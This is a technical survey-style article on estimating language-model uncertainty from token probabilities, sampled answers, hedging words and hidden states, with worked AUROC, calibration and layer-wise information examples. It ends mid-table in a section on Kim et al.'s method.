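# Estimating a language model's uncertainty from its hidden states, and the limits of such estimates

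## Hidden states, kinds of uncertainty, and how an estimate is scored

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It writes false answers as fluently as true ones, and researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Uncertainty estimation is the attempt to give each answer a number that tracks its chance of being wrong, so that a person or a program can check or withhold the doubtful answers. Some methods compute this number from the text itself, and others from the probabilities the model assigned while writing it. A third group uses the model's hidden states, which are the vectors the network computes before it produces each word. These vectors contain far more numbers than the answer has words, and researchers hope that some of those numbers carry additional information about error.

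A model's text alone can be a poor guide to its uncertainty. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for the best cookbook by Jamie Feldman, who is probably fictional. The reply named a book that does not exist. When they asked about its confidence, the model produced an apology and a second title, a real book by a different author.

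### From text to hidden states

Software first splits text into tokens. A token is a piece of a word, often three or four characters long, though very common words usually get their own token. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward network then transforms each vector. A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer. A model with 32 layers that processes a 20-token question therefore computes 640 hidden states, each typically a few thousand numbers long.

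Layers in most current models add to the vector they receive and do not replace it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state that enters layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell(h_\ell)$ is what the layer contributes. The final hidden state is thus any earlier one plus all the contributions that came after it.

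After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector (LayerNorm) and multiplies it by a large matrix, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Vocabularies range from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to more than 250,000 in BLOOM, a multilingual open model. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 would become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

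### Reading an early layer through the output step

The hidden state at layer 10 has the same length as the one at the last layer, so a researcher can feed it directly into the output step. This method, called the logit lens, gives a distribution over next tokens for every layer. *LLM Microscope* (2025), a paper on what a model's internals reveal about the correctness of its answers, gives the formula as $z_\ell = W_U h_\ell$, where $z_\ell$ is the scores. The version that Belrose and colleagues give keeps the LayerNorm. Both versions leave out whatever the later layers would contribute.

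On GPT-2 the successive readings move fairly steadily towards the final prediction, but the method works much less well on other models. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and the small model OPT-125M, the top reading in more than half the layers was often the current input token instead of a plausible next token. The readings are also biased towards some vocabulary items. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average reading differed from the average final output by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, measured by KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. For comparison, the average final outputs of a very small and a much larger Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits.

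The trouble arises partly because layers represent the same features in different ways, while the output step fits only the last layer's representation. The tuned lens inserts a learned translation for each layer, $z_\ell = W_U(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$, and adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final distribution. This removed most of the bias and gave much better predictions at every depth.

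A probe, like a lens, takes a hidden state as input. It is a small classifier that predicts something a researcher has labelled, such as whether the answer is correct. A lens is trained to match the model's final output, so its training does not reward learning anything beyond that output. A probe is useful because it can pick up information that the output step never uses. However, it can also pick up patterns in the labelled examples that play no part in the model's own behaviour, and a good probe score does not by itself show which kind of information the probe is using.

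### Four sources of an estimate

The cheapest source is output confidence, a score computed from the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of the whole answer, but this product shrinks with every added token, so most researchers take a geometric mean. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, define uncertainty as one minus

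$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the tokens of the answer. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean 0.6. The correction for length helps in practice but has little theory behind it.

A more serious weakness is that these probabilities belong to wordings. A model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" has no real doubt about the capital of France, yet each wording gets a middling score. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this by turning to a different source, the agreement among several sampled answers to the same question. Their measure, semantic entropy, takes three steps. The model first generates a number of answers. A second, smaller model then groups the answers that mean the same,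 on the rule that two answers share a meaning if each implies the other in the context of the question. Finally one adds up the probabilities within each group $c$ and computes the entropy over groups,

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x).$$

Their worked example has three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy is 0.94. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, but the first two merge into a group with probability 0.9 and the semantic entropy drops to 0.33.

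The grouping step is fairly accurate. Against 300 hand-labelled answers, it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational ones. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a mistake. Asked about the launch of a television service, the model gave the full date in some samples and only the year in one. The method counted these as different meanings and reported uncertainty where there was almost none. The paper also introduced a version that needs no probabilities, only the share of samples in each group. Nine answers of Paris and one of London again give an entropy of 0.33. No version can detect an error that the model repeats every time, because perfect agreement has an entropy of zero whether the answer is true or false.

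Verbalised confidence is confidence expressed in the model's own text, either as a number ("85% sure") or through hedging words such as "probably". To turn hedges into a score, Tao and colleagues use a second model to rate how much doubt the wording conveys. In a related method, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability on "True" as the score, which they call P(True). This method belongs with those that need output probabilities because it uses the probability on "True" rather than the model's written reply.

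The remaining source of an estimate is the model's hidden states. Kadavath and colleagues came close to using them with P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. They attached a classifier to the top of the model, trained it on questions the model had got right or wrong, and took the value at the last token of the question. Farquhar and colleagues simplified this by leaving the language model unchanged and fitting a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to the model's final hidden state.

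| Source of the estimate | What the user needs | Answers to generate |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | Token probabilities | One |
| Agreement among samples | Text; token probabilities if available | Several |
| Verbalised confidence | Text | One |
| Hidden states | Internal vectors, and labelled examples to train a probe | One, or none if the probe reads only the question |

The second column of the table determines who can use each method. Anyone who downloads an open model can read every vector in it, but companies run closed models on their own servers and usually return only text. Even token probabilities have become hard to get. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, a guide to calling its Claude models with code written for OpenAI's, lists requests for token log-probabilities as "Ignored". On OpenAI's developer forum, the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes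 the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", and in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer could get them only after turning off the model's reasoning. Hidden states are even harder to get. Tao and colleagues compared 80 open and closed models and left out methods based on internal states because closed models don't expose them. Most research on hidden states uses open models, and applying it to a closed model requires the cooperation of the company that runs it.

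### What the word "uncertainty" covers

Researchers use "uncertainty" for at least three different targets. Two of them are whether a particular answer is wrong and whether the model lacks the knowledge to answer the question. The second depends on the model and the question, not on any single answer. Kadavath and colleagues write the probability that the model knows the answer as P(IK). By their definition, if a model answers correctly in seven samples out of ten, the true P(IK) is 0.7, even though each of the ten answers is either right or wrong. They describe P(True), the probability that a particular answer is correct, as a question about the world and P(IK) as a question about the model.

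The third target is answerability, or whether the question has a determinate answer given the context or the facts. It does not depend on the model. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 18 models could distinguish unanswerable questions from ones that may be too hard for them. Some of the questions are school mathematics problems with a necessary piece of information removed, so that nobody could solve them. Others are mathematical olympiad problems with a unique solution. The models often confused the two kinds. A user can supply the missing information in the first case, but a problem that is too hard for the model calls for a calculator, a search engine or a better model. A user who is told only "I don't know" cannot tell which of these would help.

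An older distinction applies to all of these targets. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more knowledge would remove it and aleatoric if it is inherent in the thing being predicted. Shorinwa and colleagues illustrate epistemic uncertainty with the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2. GPT-4o mini answered 6, but the digit is 5 (the root begins 1.41421356, and rounding to seven places gives 6). More training could correct this error. Their example of aleatoric uncertainty is tomorrow's temperature, which a model could not predict with certainty however much data it was trained on.

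Aleatoric uncertainty corresponds only loosely to unanswerable questions. A model asked to name a prime number below ten may spread its answers evenly over 2, 3, 5 and 7. The semantic entropy is then 1.39, higher than in any of the examples above, although the question is answerable and every answer is correct. In the opposite case, the incomplete mathematics problem, more training would not help but one sentence from the user would. Whether uncertainty is "reducible" depends on who is supposed to supply the knowledge. Ren and colleagues replace the older pair of terms with their own, and Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

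There is some evidence that hidden states help to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) studied uncertainty about single tokens of ordinary text. There is essentially one way to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in", but there are many ways to continue "Vänern is". The true probabilities for such text are unknown, so they used a larger model's predictions in their place. Where a small model was uncertain and the large one was nearly certain, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. Where both were uncertain, they counted it as roughly aleatoric. Probes on the small model's hidden states distinguished these cases with an AUROC above 0.9 (a ranking score, explained below, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Probes trained on Wikipedia still exceeded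 0.8 on computer code.

The small model's output entropy correlates strongly with the large model's, so the probes might have merely recovered it. To rule this out, Ahdritz and colleagues trained separate probes for tokens within narrow bands of the small model's entropy, where the correlation is negligible. However, their basic task left out tokens on which the large model's entropy was intermediate, which makes the sorting easier. The method also wrongly classes uncertainty about a fact unknown to both models as aleatoric.

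### Ranking and calibration

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. When confidence scores are evaluated this way, correct answers are the positive cases and wrong answers the negative ones. Suppose a method gives three correct answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

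Another thing to ask is whether the scores mean what they appear to mean as probabilities. A method is calibrated if, among the answers it scores at 0.8, about 80% are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the $n$ answers into $M$ bins by score and computes

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, acc the share of them that are correct and conf their average score. With one bin below 0.5 and one above, the lower bin of the example holds 0.4 and 0.2: average score 0.30, half of them correct, a gap of 0.20. The upper bin holds 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6: average 0.73, two thirds correct, a gap of 0.07. Weighted by size, the gaps give an ECE of 0.12.

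Halving every score leaves their order unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But all five scores now fall into the lower bin, with an average of 0.28 against an accuracy of 0.60, and the ECE rises to 0.32. Conversely, a method that gives every answer a score of 0.6 matches the overall accuracy exactly and has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Scores for the five answers | AUROC | ECE (two bins) | Brier score |
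|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| All halved | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| All set to 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The Brier score in the last column is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and both kinds of failure raise it. Another drawback of ECE is that it depends on the bins. With a single bin for all five original scores, it would be 0.04 instead of 0.12. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Tao and colleagues also use ten bins but weight them by size, and they report a variant designed for unevenly spread scores. Calibration figures from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

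AUROC is the better measure of whether hidden states contain information about error, because it measures how well the estimates rank answers, and rescaling the estimates cannot fix a bad ranking. A distorted scale is often easy to correct afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues, for example, took a model that looked miscalibrated after training on human feedback and made it fairly well calibrated on several tests by adjusting a single number.

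Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues obtained an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.687 for their classifier on hidden states. A score of 0.79 means that a correct answer outranks a wrong one about four times in five. The low figure for hidden states is weak evidence on its own, because the classifier was deliberately simple, used only the final hidden state and was trained on 400 examples per dataset. Ahdritz and colleagues, working on a different task, found that the middle layers worked best.

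A high AUROC does not guarantee that a score measures uncertainty. In the comparison by Tao and colleagues, scores based on hedging words ranked the smallest models' answers surprisingly well. These models often failed to follow the instructions, and the judging model marked such replies as uncertain. Many of those replies were also wrong.

### Accuracy when the least confident answers are withheld

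Most users of an uncertainty score want it for abstention, which means declining to answer when the score indicates high uncertainty. The natural measure is the accuracy of the remaining answers. In the example, a system that answers everything is right 60% of the time. Withholding the lowest-scored fifth of its answers removes the wrong answer at 0.2 and raises accuracy to 75%. Withholding two fifths also removes the correct answer at 0.4, which lowers accuracy to 67%. Withholding three fifths leaves only the answers at 0.9 and 0.7, both correct, so accuracy is 100%. An accuracy-rejection curve plots these accuracies against the share of answers withheld.

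Farquhar and colleagues summarise the curve by the area under it, which they call AURAC. They use "rejection accuracy at 80%" to mean the accuracy on the 80% of questions that the system still answers. The area also depends on how accurate the model is before any answers are withheld. In the example, averaging the accuracies with none, one, two, three and four of the five answers withheld gives 0.80. Even a perfect ranking would reach only 0.87, because two of the five answers are wrong. AURAC is therefore a fair way to compare methods on the same model and questions, but it is poorly suited to comparing results across models.

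Halving the scores does not change this curve, because the answers still drop out in the same order. But it matters a great deal to a system whose threshold was fixed in advance. A system that answers only when the score is above 0.5 would give three answers with the original scores and none with the halved scores.

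## Tomani et al. (2024): abstaining on output probabilities and hedging words

In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) estimated uncertainty using only a model's token probabilities and the hedging words in its replies, not its hidden states. Token probabilities helped to identify wrong answers but were of little use for questions that have no answer, while hedging words showed the opposite pattern. Anyone who claims that hidden states add information therefore has to specify which type of failure they mean and which simpler signal they are comparing against.

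### Four measures taken from the output

The simplest measure is the negative log-likelihood of a single answer $s$ with $L$ tokens,

$$NLL(x) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log p(s_l \mid s_{<l}, x).$$

For the two-token answer used earlier, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, this value is 1.02. Unlike the geometric mean, it doesn't adjust for length, so a long correct answer may look more uncertain than a short wrong one.

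Predictive entropy averages the same quantity over several sampled answers, so it also rises when there are many ways to phrase one answer. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping the answers by meaning, but Tomani and colleagues compute it differently from the formula in the previous section. They average the negative logarithms of the groups' probabilities, which gives every group equal weight, however improbable it is. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to Paris and 0.1 to London, their formula gives 1.20, whereas the earlier one gives 0.33. Both formulas give 0.69 for an even split between the two cities, so the equal-weight version wrongly treats the even split as less uncertain.

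The fourth measure, In-Dialogue Uncertainty, is the number of hedge words, such as "perhaps" or "maybe", in a reply to a prompt that does not mention confidence. Tomani and colleagues took their list of hedges from earlier work on informal text.

### The models and the questions

All the question-answering experiments used Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of open models, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each size has a base version, trained only to predict text, and a chat version, trained further on human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

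The paper tested correctness on five question sets. TriviaQA and SciQA require answers from memory, CoQA supplies a paragraph to read, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need some unstated reasoning, and GSM8K has school arithmetic problems. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. On 200 TriviaQA answers, accuracy was 85.0% by this rule and 87.5% by human marking. On SciQA, the figures were 65.0% and 77.0%, so the rule probably marked a fair number of correct answers there as wrong.

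For unanswerable questions, Tomani et al. used SelfAware, a dataset that Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* Yin and colleagues collected 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks. Three annotators with access to search engines judged each question independently, and Yin and colleagues kept only the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable. They then used a sentence-similarity model to select 2,337 answerable questions from the existing datasets SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones.

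The authors sorted a random sample of 100 unanswerable questions by hand:

| Reason there is no definite answer | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 27% | Whether one would rather go into space or to the deepest part of the sea |
| No scientific consensus | 25% | Whether we are alone in the universe |
| Philosophical | 23% | How God came from nothingness |
| Speculation about the future | 15% | The fastest form of transport in 2050 |
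| Too many variables | 10% | How long John's money will last |

Some of these labels are debatable. John has earned 24 dollars and spends "3 or 5" a week, so the money lasts either 8 weeks or just under 5, and a careful reply could give both answers. Two volunteers who sorted 100 of the questions reached an average F1 score of 84.93%, which combines the share of unanswerable questions they found with the share of their "unanswerable" labels that were correct. The two halves of the dataset also come from different sources, so the wording of a question may reveal its label.

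### Different signals for different failures

The table gives the AUROC of each measure, averaged over the five question sets in the columns for wrong answers.

| Measure | Wrong answers, base | Wrong answers, RLHF | Unanswerable, base | Unanswerable, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
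| Hedge words | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

In the feedback-trained models, semantic entropy distinguishes wrong answers from correct ones fairly well, while hedge words do barely better than guessing. For unanswerable questions, hedge words do better than semantic entropy. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't improve the average score, since semantic entropy and predictive entropy both score 0.69. The negative log-likelihood of a single answer scores nearly as well and takes much less compute.

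The scores behind these averages vary widely by task. Semantic entropy reached 0.85 on TriviaQA but 0.63 on StrategyQA, where hedge words did just as well (0.64). On GSM8K nearly every signal was close to chance. Predictive entropy scored 0.51, hedge words 0.54 and semantic entropy 0.43, while negative log-likelihood did best, at 0.60.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) suggests one reason for the failure on arithmetic. The researchers took 50 samples per question and checked whether the share of samples that gave the most common answer matched that answer's chance of being right. Base models that answered GSM8K problems immediately were well calibrated. When the same models wrote out their reasoning first, the most common answer was almost always correct, even though many samples disagreed with it. On their account, agreement is informative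 when the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to arrive at each answer. It usually cannot do this for a multi-step calculation. The experiment measured calibration, not ranking, so it only partly explains the GSM8K result.

Abstention improves accuracy when the ranking is good. The feedback-trained model answered 84.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly. Withholding the 5% of answers with the highest semantic entropy raised accuracy on the rest to 86.0%, and withholding 25% raised it to 92.6%. Out of 100 answers, withholding 25 removes about 10 wrong answers and 15 correct ones, and five or six wrong answers remain.

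On SelfAware, when models abstained if the number of hedge words passed a threshold, they refused about half of the unanswerable questions and 10% of the answerable ones, or roughly 516 justified refusals and 234 mistaken ones. This ratio depends heavily on how common unanswerable questions are. If they made up one question in twenty, the same threshold would give 25 justified refusals and 95 mistaken ones per thousand questions.

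Tomani and colleagues also compared unanswerable questions directly with answerable ones that the model got wrong. Hedge words separated the two with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.47 for semantic entropy. The feedback-trained model used an average of 1.92 hedge words in wrong answers, 1.67 in all replies to answerable questions, and 4.79 in replies to unanswerable ones. Semantic entropy may have performed poorly because a chat model can answer an unanswerable question the same way every time. For example, if asked about life elsewhere in the universe, it might always reply that nobody knows, so its samples would agree and the entropy would be low.

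In a separate test with prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, measures based on token probabilities were good at identifying the feedback-trained model's unsafe replies, but hedge words were of little use.

### What a count of hedge words can show

Tomani and colleagues describe their filter as avoiding 50% of hallucinations, but their labels record the type of question, not whether the model made anything up. The result for unanswerable questions therefore shows that the text of an ordinary reply contains information about the question, but not that a hallucination was prevented. For example, a model might reply that scientists disagree and that life may exist elsewhere. This is a good answer, but a filter on hedge words would withhold it because it contains several hedges, and would let through a made-up answer stated confidently.

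Counting hedging words is also a crude measure of doubt. Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024), in *You should probably read this*, point out that hedge phrases do not always indicate uncertainty, because their meaning depends on context. Hedges also differ in strength. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated the confidence of sentences from 0 to 100. "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" received an average of 55, and a sentence beginning "I cannot confirm" received 35. A plain statement with no hedge received about 78, and one beginning "I'm positive" received 90. A count of hedges misses most of these differences. It also tends to rise with the length of the reply, because it is a total and not a rate.

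Even when hedging is measured better, it remains a weak signal of wrong answers. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, had people classify the hedging in replies from five recent open models to 142 factual questions. Hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong more often than the others (64.0% against 40.2%), but the models hedged too rarely to flag most wrong answers, 75.3% of which contained no hedge.

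The same experiment suggests that hedging may not be a general sign of unanswerable questions. Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with its subject removed, so that a question about the chief Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined in 33.7% of cases and otherwise guessed. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong guesses and 22.3% of their wrong answers to the complete questions, which was not a statistically significant difference. SelfAware mostly contains questions about open debates, predictions and matters of taste, which people also discuss in cautious language. Hedging may be a better sign of those subjects than of missing information.

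Asking a model for a confidence number gives it a second task, rating its own answer, and the wording of the request can influence the rating. Counting the hedge words in an answer requires no extra request, but the count doesn't correspond to any particular probability that the answer is wrong.

### Output confidence after instruction tuning

Llama 2 is now an old model family, so its exact scores are a poor guide to current systems. The effect of further training on output confidence remains more relevant. Tomani and colleagues found that the feedback-trained models gave less varied answers and assigned them higher probabilities. For wrongly answered SelfAware questions, mean predictive entropy was 10.34 in the base model and 4.63 after feedback training. The AUROC for wrong answers did not fall, however, so the training changed the scale of the uncertainty scores much more than their order.

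Later studies have mostly examined the size of the effect by comparing base models with instruction-tuned ones, which are trained further to follow requests, often with human feedback. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, August 2026) tested three such pairs on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Calibration error rose in all nine comparisons, by 0.5 to 21 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, accuracy barely changed (71.8% before and 71.7% after), but the model became much more confident. The entropy over the answer options, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.43 to 0.13, and calibration error rose from 4.4% to 21.3%.

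People also prompt chat models differently from base models, which could itself affect the models' confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effects of tuning and chat format by running six instruction-tuned models with and without the usual format. Tuning alone raised the calibration error on MMLU by 13.1 percentage points on average, and the chat format added another 2.7. The models also gave an answer a P(True) about 16 points higher when the prompt presented it as their own rather than the user's.

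Nakkiran and colleagues explain why calibration depends on the type of training. Pretraining penalises a model according to the probability it gave to the actual text, so a model that gives 70% to answers that are right only 60% of the time could reduce its penalty by lowering its confidence. Training that rewards preferred or correct answers does not correct overconfidence in this way. In one family of models based on Mistral-7B, the version tuned to imitate example replies remained fairly well calibrated, but the version with additional preference training became clearly overconfident.

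In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with "internal confidence" in 30 models. They measured internal confidence as the probability of the chosen answer, or as semantic entropy for free-form questions, and did not read hidden states. In instruction-tuned models, these probabilities often clustered near 1. The confidence these models stated also tended to be high, and its calibration error was 0.287, compared with 0.191 in base models. Across individual questions, the average correlation between stated and output confidence was only 0.135.

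Scores that are close together can still be in the right order, so this finding does not contradict the stable AUROCs in Llama 2. But a threshold chosen for a base model may reject almost nothing after tuning. When a model repeats itself, methods that count agreement among a few samples also give many questions exactly the same score, so they cannot rank those questions.

Rescaling cannot help when the model is consistently wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a test of semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. With five samples per question, mean entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for correct ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. The models had learned many of the misconceptions and repeated them with little variation.

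## Kim et al. (2024): measuring at every layer how much the context helps

On SelfAware, semantic entropy did little to identify unanswerable questions, and hedge words may have reflected a question's subject more than any missing information. In *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, Kim, Bibi and colleagues (2024) instead measured, at every layer, how much a passage helps a model predict a question about it. If the passage helps very little, they conclude that it probably does not contain the answer. The method can rank questions without labelled examples, extra training or a generated answer.

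The paper first appeared in December 2024. Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2025) published a revised version under the same main title at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2025. The results below on efficiency, accuracy, calibration and the wording of instructions come from the revised version. The fish example and the explanations for the differences between methods and models come from the first.

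### Computing the score

The model first processes the passage followed by the question. At each layer, the question's hidden states go through the output step, as in the logit lens, which gives probabilities for the next token. The surprise, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next in the question. For example, a token with a probability of 1/16 has a surprise of 4 bits. Averaging over the question's tokens gives $H_\ell(Q \mid C)$, the average surprise at layer $\ell$ with the context $C$.

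The model then processes the question alone, which gives $H_\ell(Q \mid \varnothing)$. The difference between the two is the amount by which the passage reduced the surprise at that layer. Layer-wise usable information, or LI, is the sum of these differences:

$$LI(c \to q) = \sum_{\ell}\bigl[H_\ell(Q \mid \varnothing) - H_\ell(Q \mid C)\bigr].$$

Suppose a model has two layers and is given two questions. Without the passage, each question has a surprise of 6.0 bits at the first layer and 4.0 bits at the second. The passage contains the answer to only one of the questions.

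| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | LI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: surprise with the passage | 5.0 | 2.5 | |
| Answerable: reduction | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Unanswerable: surprise with the passage | 5.8 | 4.3 | |
| Unanswerable: reduction | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The passage makes the answerable question easier to predict at both layers. It makes the unanswerable one slightly easier to predict at the first layer and slightly harder at the second, so the total is close to zero. Because LI is a sum over layers, its size also depends on how many layers the model has, so a threshold set for one model does not apply to a deeper one.

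### Usable information

In Shannon's information theory, mutual information measures how much an observer with unlimited computing power can learn about one variable from another. An encrypted passage would therefore carry as much information as the original, because such an observer could break the code, even though the passage is useless to a language model that cannot.

Xu and colleagues (2020) dealt with this by defining information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as all the versions of a certain neural network:

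$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

The first term is the lowest average surprise about $Y$ that any predictor in the family can reach without $X$, and the second is the lowest that any can reach with $X$. Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to single examples by fine-tuning one model with the input and another without it, then comparing the probabilities the two assign to the correct label. If the input barely raises the probability, the example is hard for that kind of model.

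Processing can increase usable information. Decrypting a passage adds no Shannon information, by the data processing inequality, but it makes the passage much more useful to a reader with limited computing ability. Each layer of a language model is also a processing step, and Kim and colleagues found that usable information rose and fell repeatedly from layer to layer. The score at the final layer could also rank datasets very differently from LI, the sum over all layers. Of their three datasets, CoQA had the lowest final-layer score but the highest LI.

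The theory assumes the best predictor in the family, but Kim and colleagues use a pretrained model as it is and assume that it is close enough to the best one. The best predictor can always ignore an unhelpful passage, so its average usable information cannot fall below zero, and the first version of the paper lists this among the properties of LI. With a fixed model, the average can be negative. In the revised text, the average LI on QuAC, a set of questions about passages, is between −4 and −5 when the prompt contains no instruction, which means that by this measure the passage makes the questions harder to predict.

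Kim and colleagues interpret these negative values as high uncertainty, but the output step may also be partly responsible for them. Belrose and colleagues found that direct readings of early layers were often uninterpretable or biased, and LI gives those layers the same weight as the last one. A tuned lens could show how much of the negative total comes from poor readings, but it would require training.

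### Detecting unanswerable questions

The main experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and two sizes of Microsoft's Phi-3, with 3.8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The headline results come from the smallest model. The questions came from CoQA, QuAC and CondaQA, which has 14,182 question-answer pairs about passages that contain negation. Half the questions in each test were answerable from the passage. On all three datasets, LI had a higher AUROC than every baseline, including P(True), semantic entropy, predictive entropy and the usable information of the first or last layer alone.

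Kim and colleagues attribute the weakness of semantic entropy to how little the models' answers vary, which may also explain its poor results on SelfAware. LI avoids this problem because it does not depend on sampled answers.

Their explanation for why Llama 3 8B did better than the larger Phi-3 14B is less convincing. They attribute it to Llama's caution. Llama more often replied "No" when they asked whether it could answer from the passage, and half of the questions were unanswerable. That could help if the replies were scored, but the AUROC of LI depends only on how the score ranks questions, and neither the share of unanswerable questions nor a general tendency to reply "No" affects a ranking.

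They also report that the AUROC rose when they rejected the 10%, 20% or 30% of questions with the lowest LI, and take this as further evidence that low scores indicate unanswerable questions. Whether the rise supports this depends on how they treated the rejected questions. Suppose two answerable questions score 0.9 and 0.3, and two unanswerable ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The AUROC is 0.75. Dropping the question at 0.1 lowers it to 0.50, because that question scored below both answerable ones. Removing correctly ranked unanswerable questions therefore cannot explain a rise. In the paper's first version, they describe counting rejected questions as unanswerable. If this means changing their labels, rejecting the lower two questions in the example would raise the AUROC to 1, but only because the answerable question at 0.3 would be mislabeled as unanswerable.

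The method adds little computation to an ordinary pass over the passage and question, because its second pass covers only the question, which is short. CoQA passages average 271 words and its questions 5.5. Kim and colleagues estimate the total computation at 1.02 ordinary passes on CoQA, 1.01 on QuAC and 1.16 on CondaQA, where the questions are longer. They estimate about 11 passes for P(True), because they show the model ten worked examples, and about 100 for semantic entropy. The semantic entropy estimate assumes 50 sampled answers, each with a prompt that contains 20 worked examples. Semantic entropy can use far fewer samples, such as the five per question in the TruthfulQA test, so the difference in computation is usually smaller, though still large.

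### Two more datasets

In the revised paper, Kim and colleagues also compare LI with an answerability probe based on earlier work by Slobodkin and colleagues, using SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) and Natural Questions (real search queries). The figures are percentages of correct classifications, first without an instruction and then with the added question "Is this answerable?"

| Method | SQuAD, none | SQuAD, added | Natural Questions, none | Natural Questions, added |
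|---|---|---|---|---|
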